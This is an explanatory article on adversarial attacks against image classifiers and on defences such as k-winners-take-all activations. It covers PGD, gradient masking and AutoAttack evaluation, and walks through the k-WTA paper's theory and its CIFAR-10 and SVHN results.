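# Changing activations and training losses to resist adversarial examples: k-winners-take-all, max-Mahalanobis centres and how such defences are tested

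## Adversarial examples, attacks and what counts as robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most research concerns images. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often switch to an unrelated label, with high confidence, after pixel changes that a person cannot see. Researchers described this weakness in neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences, but most failed under careful attack.

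Some of these defences change the network rather than the data, replacing either the activation function, which each layer applies to its internal values, or the loss, which training minimises. Two well-known examples appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A k-winners-take-all activation keeps the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The max-Mahalanobis centre loss draws the images of each class towards a fixed point. Both papers reported considerable accuracy under attack, but later attacks removed nearly all of it. Explaining this drop requires knowing how attacks work and what a failed attack proves.

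### Budgets and threat models

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$. In the definition that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use, a second image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies close to $x$ and the classifier gives it a label other than $y$. "Close" needs a measure of distance and a limit, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Two measures dominate:

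$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(x'_i-x_i)^2}\le\epsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each colour value separately, so an attacker may change all of them a little, while the $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may move up or down by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

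The budget is part of the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, in assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender should keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction. A claim of robustness can be refuted only if it comes with a threat model, and an attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the stated limits.

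Carlini and colleagues concede that these norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may rotate an image or repaint part of it. They argue for keeping them because a network that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under freer ones. The budget must also be small enough that the attack doesn't change the image's true label. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Even 8/255 is too large for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of those images no longer match their labels.

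### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why imperceptible changes can matter so much. It computes a score $w^\top x$ from a weight vector $w$ and decides by the score's sign. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the most effective perturbation is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score then changes by $\epsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with $n$ even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed.

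Suppose the input is CIFAR-sized and every weight has size 0.05. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the change to each value moves the score by less than 0.002, but the 3,072 changes together move it by about 4.8. Random noise of the same size per value mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.09. This is why a network can tolerate noise well and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the construction on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

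They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, being close to linear around each image. This claim has held up less well. In a direct test reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), images and their adversarial counterparts lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the direction of attack crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The adding-up argument still applies within each piece, and an attacker on a deep network just has to recompute the direction after every short move.

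### Following the gradient

A classification network ends by giving each class $i$ a score, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the true class $y$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Training computes how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker with access to the network can keep the weights fixed, compute how the loss depends on the image, and adjust the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), $x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.

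Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
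4. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the valid colour range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check the label.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back and $\theta$ for the network's weights,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects the result back onto a ball instead of a box.

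PGD also supplies the most durable defence, adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation $\delta$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. In practice, the defender attacks each batch of training images with PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

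Adversarial training depends on a good inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD.

### Attackers who see less

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights and gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use, and three of its categories don't need the target's gradients.

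Score-based attacks use only the model's logits or probabilities. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used one such attack, SPSA, against several published defences. SPSA randomly nudges every pixel up or down, measures the loss there and at the opposite nudge, and uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many nudges gives an estimated gradient, which replaces the true one in an otherwise ordinary attack.

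Transfer attacks work because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. The attacker trains a substitute network, crafts adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested this method on targets including a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. That classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images crafted with a substitute trained using 800 queries.

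Decision-based attacks use only the network's final label. The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from an image of random noise, which the network already labels differently from the original. It then takes a random sideways step, followed by a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Repeating this moves the image along the edge of the decision region until it is close to the original. The attack found perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed many more queries.

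A white-box attacker can run all of these as well, so full access never leaves an attacker worse off, but a particular gradient-following algorithm can still do worse than these attacks. The gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the current image. If the loss is flat or jagged there, the gradient gives no useful direction, while an attack that compares points a finite distance apart, or uses gradients from another network, may still succeed. Athalye and colleagues noticed this pattern in a defence that recodes each colour value as a string of zeros and ones. Its accuracy was reported as 80% under a white-box attack, yet examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack had evidently missed some adversarial examples, and a better one reduced accuracy to 30%.

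### Finding nothing and there being nothing

Papers on defences measure whether an attack finds an adversarial example within the budget around an image. The attack visits only a few points in a region with thousands of dimensions, so its failure does not show that the region contains no adversarial examples, though readers easily take it that way.

The relation between them is simple. For test image $i$, let $r_i=1$ if the network labels every point within the budget correctly, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i=1$ if the network still labels the image correctly after a particular attack, and 0 otherwise. An attack that stays within the budget cannot succeed where there is nothing to find, so $r_i=1$ forces $a_i=1$. Hence $r_i\le a_i$ for every image, and averaging over $N$ test images gives

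$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i r_i}_{\text{true robust accuracy}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i a_i}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}} .$$

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues make the same point in terms of loss, and define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss measured with that attack. Ordinary test accuracy has random error that shrinks as the test set grows, but a weak attack overestimates robustness however many images are tested, and only a better attack can reduce that error.

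Mądry and colleagues' results for their CIFAR-10 network show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Every row uses the same network and the same perturbation budget.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, transferred from a copy trained without adversarial examples | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
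| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who had used only the weakest attack could have reported 86% robust accuracy. Running several attacks and counting an image as not robust if any of them succeeds gives a tighter upper bound, but the true robust accuracy may still be lower.

A lower bound requires a proof that no point within the budget changes the label. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks and cover only the images examined. Without one, a defence has only an upper bound. When both bounds exist, they can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a handwritten-digit network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The attacks left 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two.

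### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a network without useful gradients. As Carlini and colleagues stress, this can make gradient attacks fail without reducing the set of perturbations that would succeed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguish three forms of gradient masking.

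**Shattered gradients** arise when an operation has no derivative or a misleading one. For example, the recoding defence mentioned above, with ten thresholds, turns a colour value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and the derivative of each digit is zero except at the jump. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the network forwards unchanged, then compute the gradient as if a smooth function $g$ replaced the problem layer $f^i$, where $g(x)\approx f^i(x)$. For the recoding, a clipped ramp replaces each jump. For a filter that returns nearly the image it received, $g(x)=x$ is often enough. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but they point in a usable direction. Without adversarial training, the recoding had appeared to give 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and BPDA reduced this to zero.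 Using $g$ on the forward pass as well worked far less well, or not at all.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at prediction time. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one resizing said little about the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over the randomness. If $t$ is a random transformation, then

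$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\nabla_x f(t_k(x)),$$

and the attacker draws $n$ transformations at each step and follows the mean gradient. The defence's authors had judged an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** can come from very long chains of computation, such as a generative model that cleans the image pixel by pixel before classification. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass one such chain, and a claimed 46% became 9%. Gradients can also vanish in an ordinary network, through the softmax. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

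$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish, and limited numerical precision may round them to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network, which had 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Just dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD work much better.

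Masking also undermines adversarial training, because the attack used during training then misses the examples the network should learn from. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The recoding defence, for example, scored 30%, against the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training alone. Diagnosing masking is still an open problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists gradient masking as "still evolving" and notes that no single procedure covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

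### AutoAttack, the standard minimum test

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to test defences without tuning an attack by hand. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step size and automatically halve it when progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one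 of them, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should be treated as one because it is not an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had withstood their own authors' attempts at adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

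New claims can be compared with published AutoAttack results. Using adversarial training and a lot of computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their scaling laws predict a plateau near 90%. Their network still held first place on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such results, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). This kind of robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks classify 82–94% of these images correctly, compared with 99.44% for an undefended reference network.

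### Where a new activation or a new loss enters

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output $h^{l-1}$, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies the activation function $\varphi$:

$$h^l=\varphi(W^l h^{l-1}+b^l).$$

The network computes the logits from the feature vector, which is the output of its last hidden layer. The logits divide the space of all possible images into decision regions, one for each class. True robust accuracy can rise only if the boundaries of these regions move farther from real images.

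A new activation replaces $\varphi$ and remains after training, so it affects every prediction and every gradient that an attacker computes. It may improve the decision regions, or it may leave the boundaries about as close to the inputs as before and only make the activation's derivative useless to an attacker. In the second case, the attacker can still find adversarial examples by substituting a smooth function for the activation on the backward pass or by using an attack that needs no gradients.

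A new training loss shapes the network's weights, and through them its feature vectors, decision regions and logit scale. Someone attacking the trained network need not use this loss and can maximise any other function of the network's outputs. The new loss may move the decision boundaries away from the data, or it may make the usual attack loss flat around inputs that are still close to a boundary.

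## Building a k-winners-take-all network and the case for it

Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed replacing it with the k-winners-take-all activation, or k-WTA, which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. As the input changes, values abruptly enter or leave the set of the $k$ largest, and the network's output jumps. They wanted these jumps to be so frequent that an attacker could not make progress by following the gradient. Adversarial examples would still exist but be harder to find, which the paper describes as "evasive rather than eliminated".

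### The activation function

Suppose a layer produces a vector $y$ of $N$ values. The k-WTA activation turns entry $j$ into

$$\varphi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If several entries tie for the last place, those with the lowest positions in the vector win.

Layers differ in size, so the same $k$ would keep a larger fraction of the outputs in a small layer than in a large one. The network therefore uses a fixed sparsity ratio $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with $k=\lfloor\gamma N\rfloor$ in a layer with $N$ outputs. Giving different layers different ratios brought no clear gain, so all layers share one $\gamma$, which is the only setting that the activation adds to the network.

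A convolutional layer outputs several channels, each a grid of values. Winners could be chosen within each channel, but the paper reports the best results from flattening all $C$ channels of size $H\times W$ into one vector of length $CHW$ and choosing winners from the whole vector. In ResNet-18, the network the paper uses most, the early layers produce 64 channels of 32 × 32 values for a CIFAR-10 image, or 65,536 values. With $\gamma=0.1$, the layer keeps 6,553 of these. A value computed from one corner of the image can therefore drop to zero because a value from the opposite corner has grown, which never happens with ReLU.

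The extra computation is modest. Finding the winners takes time proportional to $N$, as ReLU does, because it requires only the $k$-th largest value, not a full sort.

Two other common operations, max-pooling and local winner-take-all (LWTA), also keep large values and discard small ones. Both divide a layer into small groups. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each group, which shrinks the layer. LWTA leaves the largest value in its place and sets the others to zero. The table applies all four operations to the values 0.8, −0.2, −0.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.9, with neighbouring pairs as the groups.

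| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.8, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 |
| Max-pooling | 0.8, 1.7, 1.1 |
| LWTA | 0.8, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0 |
| k-WTA with $k=3$ | 0, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 |

ReLU and max-pooling are continuous, so a tiny change in their input produces only a tiny change in their output. ReLU switches an entry off when its value reaches zero. When one value overtakes another as the largest in a max-pooling group, the two are equal at that moment, so the output doesn't jump. When the winner changes in LWTA or k-WTA, the new winner is in a different position and the next layer multiplies it by different weights, so that layer's output can jump.

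### How a small change causes a jump

Take a layer with the values (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, −0.2) and let $k=2$. The activation keeps the two largest entries and outputs (0.9, 0.50, 0, 0). If the third entry rises by 0.02, to 0.51, it overtakes the second, and the output becomes (0.9, 0, 0.51, 0). Suppose a unit in the next layer has weight +3 on the second entry, −3 on the third and zero on the others.

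| Activation | Unit's value before | Unit's value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 | −3 × 0.51 = −1.53 | −3.03 |
| ReLU | 1.50 − 1.47 = 0.03 | 1.50 − 1.53 = −0.03 | −0.06 |

The same change has about fifty times the effect under k-WTA. The gradient doesn't reflect this because k-WTA initially sets the third entry to zero, so the unit's derivative with respect to that entry is also zero.

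The general formula follows from the moment of the swap. Let entry $i$ be the smallest winner and entry $j$ the largest loser, and let all values change smoothly. The two entries can change places only when they are equal. Call their common value $x^*$, and let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the columns of the next layer's weight matrix that multiply them. Just before the swap, the pair contributes $W_ix^*$ to the next layer, and just after it, $W_jx^*$. All other contributions change smoothly, so the jump is

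$$(W_j-W_i)\,x^* .$$

In the example, this gives (−3 − 3) × 0.50 = −3. The remaining −0.03 comes from the third entry continuing to rise, from 0.50 to 0.51.

The jump is proportional to $x^*$, the threshold for winning, and a smaller $\gamma$ raises this threshold. If a layer's values are normally distributed around zero, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean at $\gamma=0.2$ and 1.28 at $\gamma=0.1$, so halving $\gamma$ makes a typical jump about 50% larger. At $\gamma=0.5$ the threshold would be close to zero, and k-WTA would behave much like ReLU. In a deep network, a jump in one layer can also reorder the values in the next and cause further swaps there.

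### Earlier winner-take-all networks

Networks that pick out the largest of a set of numbers go back at least to Stephen Grossberg's work of 1973. In the late 1980s, Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa extended the idea to the $K$ largest of $N$ numbers in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*. In their network, every unit inhibits every other, and a constant input of $2K-N$ to each unit sets the number of winners. With $K=2$ and starting values (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1), the first and third units settle at a positive value and the other two at a negative one. The final state therefore shows which units won but not how large their starting values were, whereas the modern activation passes on the winning values.

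*Compete to Compute*, by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, brought local competition into networks trained by gradient descent. These networks tended to outperform those with non-competing nonlinear units and avoided catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when its training data change. The same group's follow-up, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), treated ReLU itself as a form of competition between small groups of units.

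Makhzani and Frey had already used the same function as Xiao and colleagues, for a different purpose, in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from an internal code. Makhzani and Frey kept the $k$ largest entries of this code and set the rest to zero. They noted that the computation is linear once the winners are chosen, so the selection supplies all of the nonlinearity. The function is still used under the name TopK. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses it mainly because it fixes the number of active units directly, without a penalty term that needs tuning. Neither paper uses the function for its jumps, which are the reason Xiao and colleagues chose it.

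### Training the network

A k-WTA network needs no special optimiser. On the backward pass, gradients flow unchanged through the winning entries and stop at the others, much as they do with ReLU. The gradient calculation does not account for the possibility that the set of winners might change. Convolution, pooling and normalisation layers are unchanged.

Training slows down when $\gamma$ is 0.2 or less. Each image then uses only a small part of the network, and different images use different parts. A similar problem occurs in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), where k-sparse autoencoders with a small $k$ took much longer to revive "dead" units, which never win. For small ratios, Xiao and colleagues therefore start with a larger $\gamma$ and lower it in steps. Their recipe for $\gamma=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, is:

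1. Replace every ReLU in the network with k-WTA at $\gamma=0.2$.
2. Train for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 256 images.
3. Lower $\gamma$ by 0.005 and train for two more epochs.
4. Repeat step 3 until $\gamma$ reaches 0.1.

Lowering the ratio $\gamma$ to its final value takes twenty reductions over 40 epochs, for a total of 90 epochs, compared with 80 for the ReLU networks in the same experiments. When the final ratio was below 0.2, networks trained this way were more accurate, both on unaltered images and under attack, than networks trained at that ratio from the start.

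### The argument for robustness

The authors' case rests on four premises:

1. Attacks that follow the gradient are the strongest, so resisting them raises a network's worst-case robustness.
2. As the image changes, jumps occur so often that the gradient is of little use to an attacker.
3. As the weights change, jumps matter so little that training still works.
4. An attacker cannot replace k-WTA with a smooth function and take gradients from that instead.

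They support the claims about images and weights with theorems, and the two claims about attackers with experience and experiments.

#### Jumps between nearby images

A layer's activation pattern is the set of its winning positions, and $\mathcal A(Wx+b)$ denotes the pattern that input $x$ produces in a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$. The output can jump only where the pattern changes. Theorem 1 gives a condition under which even a small change to $x$ must change the pattern.

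The theorem measures changes perpendicular to $x$. Any other input can be written as $x'=c\,(x+d\,x_\perp)$, where $x_\perp$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $x$, $d$ is the perpendicular distance and $c$ is a scaling factor. The scaling matters little because the theorem sets $b$ to zero, so multiplying $x$ by a positive $c$ multiplies every value in the layer by $c$ and leaves their ranking unchanged. Brightening an image uniformly would therefore cause no swaps.

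Let the layer have $m$ inputs and $l$ outputs, and draw every weight independently from a normal distribution. Choose a relative distance $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If

$$l\ \ge\ C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a sufficiently large constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-2^{-m}$,

$$\mathcal A(Wx+b)\neq\mathcal A(Wx'+b)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \frac{d^2}{\|x\|_2^2}\ge\beta .$$

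The formal version also requires $\gamma<0.48$ and sets aside a chance of at most 1% that some unit's weights are unusually large.

The proof relies on a wide layer having many values just above the winning threshold and many just below it. Moving $x$ sideways adds an independent random amount to each, so it is overwhelmingly likely that some value from just above ends up lower than some value from just below, which changes the pattern of winners. To extend this result from one direction to all directions, the proof uses a fine grid of them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $m$, so the layer must become wider as the input gains dimensions. Inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Therefore, if the pattern has changed everywhere at a given angle from $x$, it cannot return to the original at a larger angle.

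The theorem requires layers far wider than those in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values around 0.5, a perturbation of 8/255 per value gives a $\beta$ of at most about 0.004. With $m=3{,}072$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the condition then requires more than 100 million outputs even if $C$ is only 1, whereas the widest layers of ResNet-18 have 65,536. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so narrower layers may also change pattern at such distances, though the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also covers only a single layer with independently drawn random weights, as at the start of training, whereas a convolutional layer reuses a small set of weights across the image.

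Plots of the loss give better evidence for jumps in trained networks. They show the loss at 2,500 points, reached by moving a test image along the gradient and along a random direction. The surface was smooth for ReLU networks and full of spikes for k-WTA networks with $\gamma=0.1$. Adversarial training narrowed the range of the loss but did not remove the spikes.

The theorem and the plots give no evidence about whether adversarial examples exist. The activation pattern can change without changing the predicted label, so a network's output could jump constantly while the network still classifies every nearby image correctly. A jump could also cross a decision boundary, in which case the activation would itself create adversarial examples. True robust accuracy depends on the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, and Theorem 1 contains no term for that distance.

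#### Why training still works

The weights of a k-WTA network pass through jumps too, and gradient descent on the weights could fail for the same reason as gradient descent on the image. The authors' informal answer is that a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, so jumps are sparser among the possible weights. Theorem 2 makes part of this precise. Take $N$ training inputs, no two of which point in the same direction. If a randomly initialised layer is wide enough, then with high probability

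$$\mathcal A(Wx_i+b)\cap\mathcal A(Wx_j+b)=\varnothing\quad\text{for all } i\neq j .$$

No two inputs share a winner, so training can adjust the weights that matter for one input almost without affecting the others. The next layer can then provably fit any set of labels exactly, by giving one winner for each input whatever weight produces the right output.

The formal proof holds $k$ fixed while the layer grows, but the networks in the experiments hold the ratio $\gamma$ fixed, which makes complete separation impossible. Each pattern occupies a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer, so at most $1/\gamma$ patterns can fit without overlapping. At $\gamma=0.1$ that allows only ten images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. The paper acknowledges that patterns overlap in practice and describes them as weakly correlated. Two unrelated patterns at this ratio would share about a tenth of their winners.

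Averaging probably explains more. The training loss sums over many images, and a small change in the weights alters the patterns of only a few of them, so the jumps nearly disappear in the total. An attacker who computes the loss for a single image gets no such smoothing. The paper also reports that these networks were not difficult to train, which is stronger evidence for this premise than Theorem 2.

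#### What the attacker can do instead

Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defences had failed because attackers approximated the hidden gradients. They argue that their method differs because it makes the gradient undefined instead of hiding it, but the gradient is undefined only at the jumps. Between jumps the layer is linear, so an attacker can compute an exact gradient at almost any image, though it stops being valid at the next jump. This is a case of what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients.

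The usual remedy, BPDA, needs a smooth substitute. The authors doubted that one could exist for a whole k-WTA network, because a slight change of pattern in an early layer can reorganise the patterns in all later ones. They wrote that they knew of no such approximation, but they did not prove that none exists. An attacker may not need one, since score-based and decision-based attacks don't use the network's gradients.

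Given that possibility, the case for the defence depends on the claim that gradient attacks are the strongest. Tramèr and colleagues identify this claim as an implicit assumption of the defence and say it is false for many functions. It is often a good rule for ordinary networks, whose gradients stay informative over a useful distance, but Xiao and colleagues applied it to a network designed to remove that property.

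### The reported results

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a budget of 0.047. There were four white-box attacks. PGD took 40 steps of size 0.003 from a random start, while PGD with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool each took about 20 steps. A fifth attack transferred PGD examples from a separate network, VGG19.

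They compared the activations under ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training: the standard method; TRADES, which adds a loss term to balance clean against robust accuracy; and "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation. In the table, "clean" means accuracy on unaltered images and "robust" means accuracy under the most effective of the five attacks.

| Training | Activation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
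|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, $\gamma=0.1$ | 89.3% | 13.1% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 84.2% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, $\gamma=0.1$ | 78.9% | 50.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% | 84.7% | 47.4% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, $\gamma=0.1$ | 76.6% | 55.0% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| Free adversarial | ReLU | 82.6% | 41.6% | 85.9% | 40.8% |
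| Free adversarial | k-WTA, $\gamma=0.1$ | 78.4% | 49.1% | 85.5% | 57.7% |

In every pairing, k-WTA raised measured robust accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by up to 5 points. Each robust figure, which the paper calls "worst-case", is the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all five attacks would have given a tighter bound.

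The pattern also held for DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet, where ordinary training with $\gamma=0.1$ gave robust accuracies of 12.3% and 18.3%. On CIFAR-10, an LWTA version of ResNet-18 with the same sparsity and ordinary training did worse than the k-WTA version on both measures, with 3.7% robust accuracy and 82.8% clean accuracy. The largest gain was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a small k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 62.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while its ReLU counterpart fell to 0%.

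#### The effect of the sparsity ratio

At $\gamma=0.2$, both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy were smaller. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.7% on clean images and 3.9% under the most effective attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 81.4% and 47.4%. Lowering the ratio from 0.2 towards 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD and reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but below about 0.1 both fell sharply.

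The authors attribute the peak to two opposing effects. A smaller $\gamma$ makes each jump larger, which hinders the attacker. But it also increases the width that Theorem 1 requires, so in a layer of fixed width the jumps lie farther apart and the gradient stays valid over longer distances. Lost capacity in a very sparse network must also play a part, since clean accuracy falls at the same point.

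#### Tests without the network's own gradients

Gradient masking cannot distort a test with random noise, though tolerance of such noise is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary ReLU network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 27.0%, while that of the k-WTA network with $\gamma=0.1$ fell from 89.3% to 50.9%. The k-WTA paper suggests that the jumps act like noise during training and so accustom the network to it. The advantage disappeared with adversarial training, where the ReLU network scored 73.9% under the same noise and the k-WTA network 69.8%.

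The transfer attacks test for masking more directly. One sign of masking, noticed by Athalye and colleagues, is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues trained two k-WTA networks from different random starting weights and attacked one with examples crafted on the other. The target kept 71.2% accuracy, compared with 13.3% under white-box PGD, and they took this as evidence against masking.

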